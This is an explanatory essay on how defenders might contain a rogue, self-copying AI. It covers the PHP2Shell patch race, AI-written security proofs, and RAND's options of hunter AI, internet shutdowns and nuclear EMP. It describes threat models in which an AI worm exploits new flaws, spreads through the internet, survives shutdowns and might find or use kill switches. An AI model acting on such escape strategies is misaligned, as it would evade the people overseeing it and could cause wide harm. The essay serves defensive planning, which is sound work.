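Guan and colleagues also suggest that companies use AI to find flaws in their own systems and automate patch testing so they can install patches sooner. Speed matters because announcing a flaw also informs attackers. The worm succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts to exploit the three newly published flaws in the simulated network. For two of those flaws, it needed only a single document of public instructions.

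In October 2026, defenders and attackers raced over two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 percent of websites. The flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer found the first signs of one flaw in 2024, while fixing a problem found in an outside audit. Nobody knew then how to turn it into an attack. Every fix had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software, and the security team decided by consensus, so the work stalled and restarted for months.

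The security company Calif began a new audit on July 30, 2026, under a program run by OpenAI, and reported a working attack on August 11. OpenAI reported the same cause that day, as did the Google-owned security company Wiz on August 24. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* that, according to Wiz's researchers, one person using AI had done in a week what would once have taken a world-class team months. The repair still took ten weeks after August 11. AI helped the PHP team sort reports, but people worked on every patch and made every decision.

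The team had planned to announce the flaws and release the patches together, after giving companies that distribute PHP an advance copy. News of the flaws leaked on October 20. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Calif had mistakenly published a video of its attack. The foundation also accuses the software company Chainguard of releasing the fix early, which let attackers study it while other users were still waiting. PHP released the patches a day early, on October 21, and companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day.

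Amazon found that someone had tried to use PHP2Shell on one of its decoy servers on October 17, before the patches came out, according to a statement quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026). Amazon didn't know how the attacker had learned of the flaws, or whether the attempt would have worked on a real server. More attempts followed in the hours before the patches' release, and *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the start of mass activity to shortly after it.

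Successful attacks were much rarer than attempts. A researcher's decoy server recorded the first confirmed one on October 24. Dream Research's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) then described an apparently Chinese campaign that took over 25 real servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. There were some signs that the attackers had used AI tools. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, counts 24 servers. Mass attacks had still not been observed in late October (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*).

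By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The lack of mass attacks doesn't prove that the patches arrived in time. Another possible explanation, which Tsai reports from the computer scientist Steve Bagley, is that the attack depends on how the server has arranged its memory, which is predictable on a test machine but changes constantly on a busy website. The people who took their sites offline on October 21 couldn't have known this, and going offline for a few hours was a reasonable precaution. The episode is the closest recent example of thousands of owners having to decide quickly whether to isolate their machines.

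Many servers will stay open to the attack. According to Greig, the security group Cisco Talos estimates that about half of the vulnerable systems may never get a patch. An analysis by VirusTotal found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000 reported versions that PHP no longer supports. The PHP team published basic fixes for three of these old versions, but somebody has to build them into each system.

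If the other half do get one, a self-copying AI that depended on this flaw would spread half as fast. Its copies would double every six days instead of every three, so it would need 14 weeks instead of seven to reach 75,000 copies. That delay would be valuable, but defenders would still have to remove copies.

### Proving that software has no such flaws

The PHP flaws had existed for more than a decade, so writing software without such flaws in the first place would help. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. A computer checks each proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. Claude had to fix bugs in some libraries before it could complete the proofs. Such work used to be very slow; experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4,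 a small operating system core.

A proof covers only the property someone specified, under stated conditions. For one library, the proof shows that test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, provided they do one thing at a time. This is the right kind of guarantee for the PHP flaws, which were memory errors, but PHP is much bigger than a typical library, and outside programmers write many of its extensions. A proof about a library also doesn't protect against stolen passwords or careless settings, and owners have to install the proven version. Proofs can therefore reduce the number of machines that an AI can enter in later years, but they offer little help once an outbreak has begun.

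### Sending an AI after an AI

The RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assumes an AI that has spread around the world or soon will, can survive without human help, and threatens a catastrophe for humanity and the American government. Vermeer considers only measures that might have global reach and that the United States could carry out quickly and alone. This rules out, for example, cutting the power to particular data centers, which Vermeer thinks would often be the better choice when the targets are known. Vermeer told Vox (*How to kill a rogue AI*, 2026) that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work.

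The least destructive of the three options is specialized AI, which could take two forms. A "hunter/killer" program would break into infected machines and delete the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up computing power with pointless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. Both would need to be good at hacking. Vermeer thinks it is safe to assume they would be, since a world with such a rogue AI would already have the technology.

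It is less clear that anyone could control the hunter or the vermin. Strict limits might make a hunter lose to a rogue AI that has none, but without them the hunter might become a second rogue AI. Vermeer would like the vermin to have a kill switch but notes that the rogue AI could find and use it. However, the hunter's owners could give it whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have only the computing power it could steal. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other two options, but calls them highly speculative.

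The history of counter-worms gives more reason for doubt. Welchia brought down networks it was supposed to protect. A hunter that spreads by itself would also start spreading later than the rogue AI, and it would have more trouble getting into machines if the rogue AI patched each one after entering it. A hunter run from a few data centers, without copying itself, would be easier to stop if it went wrong, but it would still have to enter computers in countries that hadn't agreed to it.

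### Shutting down the internet

Cutting connections would stop the AI from copying itself to new places and stop its copies from coordinating. Vermeer describes three ways to cut them, each aimed at a different part of the internet.

The first measure is to disrupt internet routing. The internet consists of some 200,000 separately run networks, which use the border gateway protocol to announce the addresses they can reach. If the largest international carriers all withdrew their announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of these carriers are outside the United States, no official list of them exists, and other networks might automatically route around the change.

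The second is the domain name system, which turns domain names into numeric addresses. Twelve organizations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Nine are American, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries, so Vermeer thinks this might be the more practical method. Other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only about a day after a shutdown. The shutdown would also hurt people more than the AI, because people can't remember numeric addresses, while a program can store the ones it uses.

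The third measure is to disconnect the physical links. Undersea cables carry over 99 percent of traffic between continents, and more than 1,000 exchange points connect networks. Shutting them all down would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, since these are hubs like those in Albert and colleagues' simulations. But satellites, connections within countries and the private cables of large technology companies would remain, and an AI could send its weights over a slower connection and wait.

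### What national shutdowns show

Governments have shut down the internet in their own countries many times. During the protests of January 2011, Egypt's government ordered the main internet providers to disconnect, and they withdrew about 3,500 routes within roughly 15 minutes. One provider, Noor, which served the stock exchange, stayed connected for three more days. Landlines still worked, so some people got online by dialing providers abroad. The cables that cross Egypt kept carrying traffic between Europe and Asia. Service returned on February 2.

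Iran used a less visible method in June 2025, during its war with Israel. Its networks kept announcing their routes, but the government filtered nearly all traffic to and from other countries. Many domestic websites kept working. In September 2025, the Taliban cut Afghanistan's fiber-optic network for about two days. The cut also disabled most telephone service, which depended on the same network, and halted banking and flights.

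These cases show that a government can disconnect a country in minutes if a few companies control its connections and have to obey. They are weak evidence that a global shutdown would work, because thousands of companies that answer to different governments control the world's connections. Closing every route is also hard. Egyptians still had several ways to reach the outside world during five days of near-total disconnection, and one such route would be enough for an AI.

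The OECD estimated the direct cost of Egypt's 2011 internet shutdown at $90 million, or $18 million a day, about 3 percent of the country's daily output. The same share of the world's output today would be roughly $9 billion a day. The real cost of a global shutdown would surely be far higher, because the OECD counted mainly lost telecommunications and internet business, and because hospitals, payments and supply chains depend on the internet much more now than Egypt's did then.

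### Why the copies would keep running

Vermeer points out that an internet shutdown could contain a rogue AI but not eradicate it. A model can run without an internet connection as long as the machine storing its weights has electricity. Copies inside one data center could also keep communicating and infecting neighboring machines over the local network. When the connections came back, the surviving copies could spread again, having had days to prepare without interference.

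The effect of a shutdown would depend on how the AI had spread. An agent that relies on a hosted model would stop as soon as it couldn't reach the provider. Infected cameras or routers that send their requests to a remote GPU machine would also lose the model that plans for them. A shutdown could therefore disable most copies of an AI worm but miss the few most important ones, which are on machines that can run the model themselves.

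A network shutdown would disconnect defenders too, as happened to some sites during the Morris worm. Defenders now get patches and removal tools over the internet, and much of the telephone system depends on it. To search isolated machines, they would need printed contact lists, radios and copies of the tools on disks before the shutdown began.

Vermeer suggests using the three options in layers, with hunter AI first, then an internet shutdown, and an electromagnetic pulse as a last resort. Hunter AI has to come before the shutdown because it travels over the same connections that a shutdown would cut. Whoever ordered the shutdown would first have to decide that further use of the hunters would not help.

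### An electromagnetic pulse

One measure would be to detonate a nuclear weapon high above the ground to ruin the hardware that the AI runs on. The explosion produces a burst of electromagnetic energy, which drives sudden high voltages through wires and circuits. At its strongest, the field reaches about 50,000 volts per meter, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimeter piece of metal and destroy small components.

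The strongest effects cover a small area. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a field above three-quarters of its maximum strength over about 100,000 square kilometers. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions would also have to be spaced out, because each one changes the upper atmosphere in a way that weakens the next, and nobody knows how long to wait between them.

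Even a direct hit from an electromagnetic pulse might not destroy the AI. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside tenfold, and data centers are often built similarly. The electrical grid is more exposed because its long wires pick up more energy. A pulse could therefore leave many of the AI's computers intact while cutting power to hospitals and water pumps. Losing the grid would also stop the AI once its backup power ran out, but people would need electricity to survive and to finish removing the AI.

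The best evidence of what an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion would do dates from July 1962, when the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometers above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. The explosion put out a few hundred streetlights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometers away, and its radiation damaged several satellites. Electronics have changed greatly since then, and Vermeer thinks only another real explosion could show what a pulse would do today.

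The decisive objection to the pulse is that other nuclear powers would see American missiles launching, couldn't tell that the target was an AI, and might fire back before anyone could explain. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable, because the weapons would have to work as hoped, the damage to the AI would have to exceed the damage to people, and every nuclear-armed country would have to hold its fire.

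The study concludes more broadly that existing tools probably wouldn't stop an AI that had spread worldwide, that countries should plan together beforehand, and that prevention matters most. The first conclusion depends partly on how capable the AI is. Vermeer's objections to the internet shutdowns assume an AI that could build its own routes through other networks. The models that copied themselves in tests needed GPUs and days to spread, and milder measures might well stop similar models.

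### Who could give the order

Owners can disconnect their own machines, and cloud companies can close accounts under their terms of service. Police generally need a court's permission to change other people's computers, as the FBI did to remove the PlugX malware. Each of these powers covers only a company's own systems or a single country's territory.

The legal basis for shutting down large parts of the internet is uncertain. An American law from the 1930s and 1940s lets the president close or take over wire communications after proclaiming a state or threat of war. No president has used it to shut down the internet, and it is unclear whether an attack by an AI acting on no one's behalf would count as war. Britain's Communications Act 2003 lets a minister suspend a provider's service to protect public safety or national security. No international body can order the world's networks to disconnect,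 so a global shutdown would depend on voluntary cooperation, as the blocking of Conficker's domains did. The chain of command is clearest for nuclear weapons, the most destructive measure, because the American president can order their use without anyone else's approval.

Planning is at an early stage. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for adding AI to the standard procedures that federal agencies follow after a cyberattack. Most of the public work on responding to a rogue AI comes from researchers. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) addresses how governments should prepare, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* offers its own scheme of responses. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played the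 president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and had to work out what the attack meant and recommend a response. Such exercises can reveal that nobody has the authority to take a step everyone assumed was possible, but they can't show whether the step would work.

### The dangers of being ready

Preparing a drastic measure makes it easier to use, including for the wrong people. Vermeer notes that security upgrades to internet routing rely on a few central certificates, and that whoever controlled them could make whole networks unreachable. Governments could use this control to shut networks down quickly, but a criminal, a hostile state or the rogue AI itself could then steal it. Governments might also misuse the power to shut down networks, as Egypt's leaders did when they cut the internet to weaken protests against them.

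A hunter AI would be riskier still to keep in reserve, because building one means creating a program that can break into almost any computer. The American government has already lost control of similar attack code, which was then used in WannaCry and NotPetya. A stolen hunter would be worse, since it could also choose its own targets.

A false alarm could cost billions of dollars a day, and officials with a ready-made switch would be under pressure to use it before they understood the problem. But without a plan, officials would have to invent a response during the crisis, unsure whom to call, and might choose a cruder measure than they needed.

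Some preparations carry much less risk than others because they are of little use to an attacker. These include contact lists, agreements between governments, drills for disconnecting single data centers, laws that set time limits on emergency powers, and making infrastructure harder to break into. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that stopping a hostile AI at the point of attack would protect people whether it had escaped or was working for a criminal, a state or a company trying to seize power. Hardening is useful even if no AI ever escapes, because a hospital with separate networks, current patches and a way to run without the internet is also better protected against ordinary ransomware.
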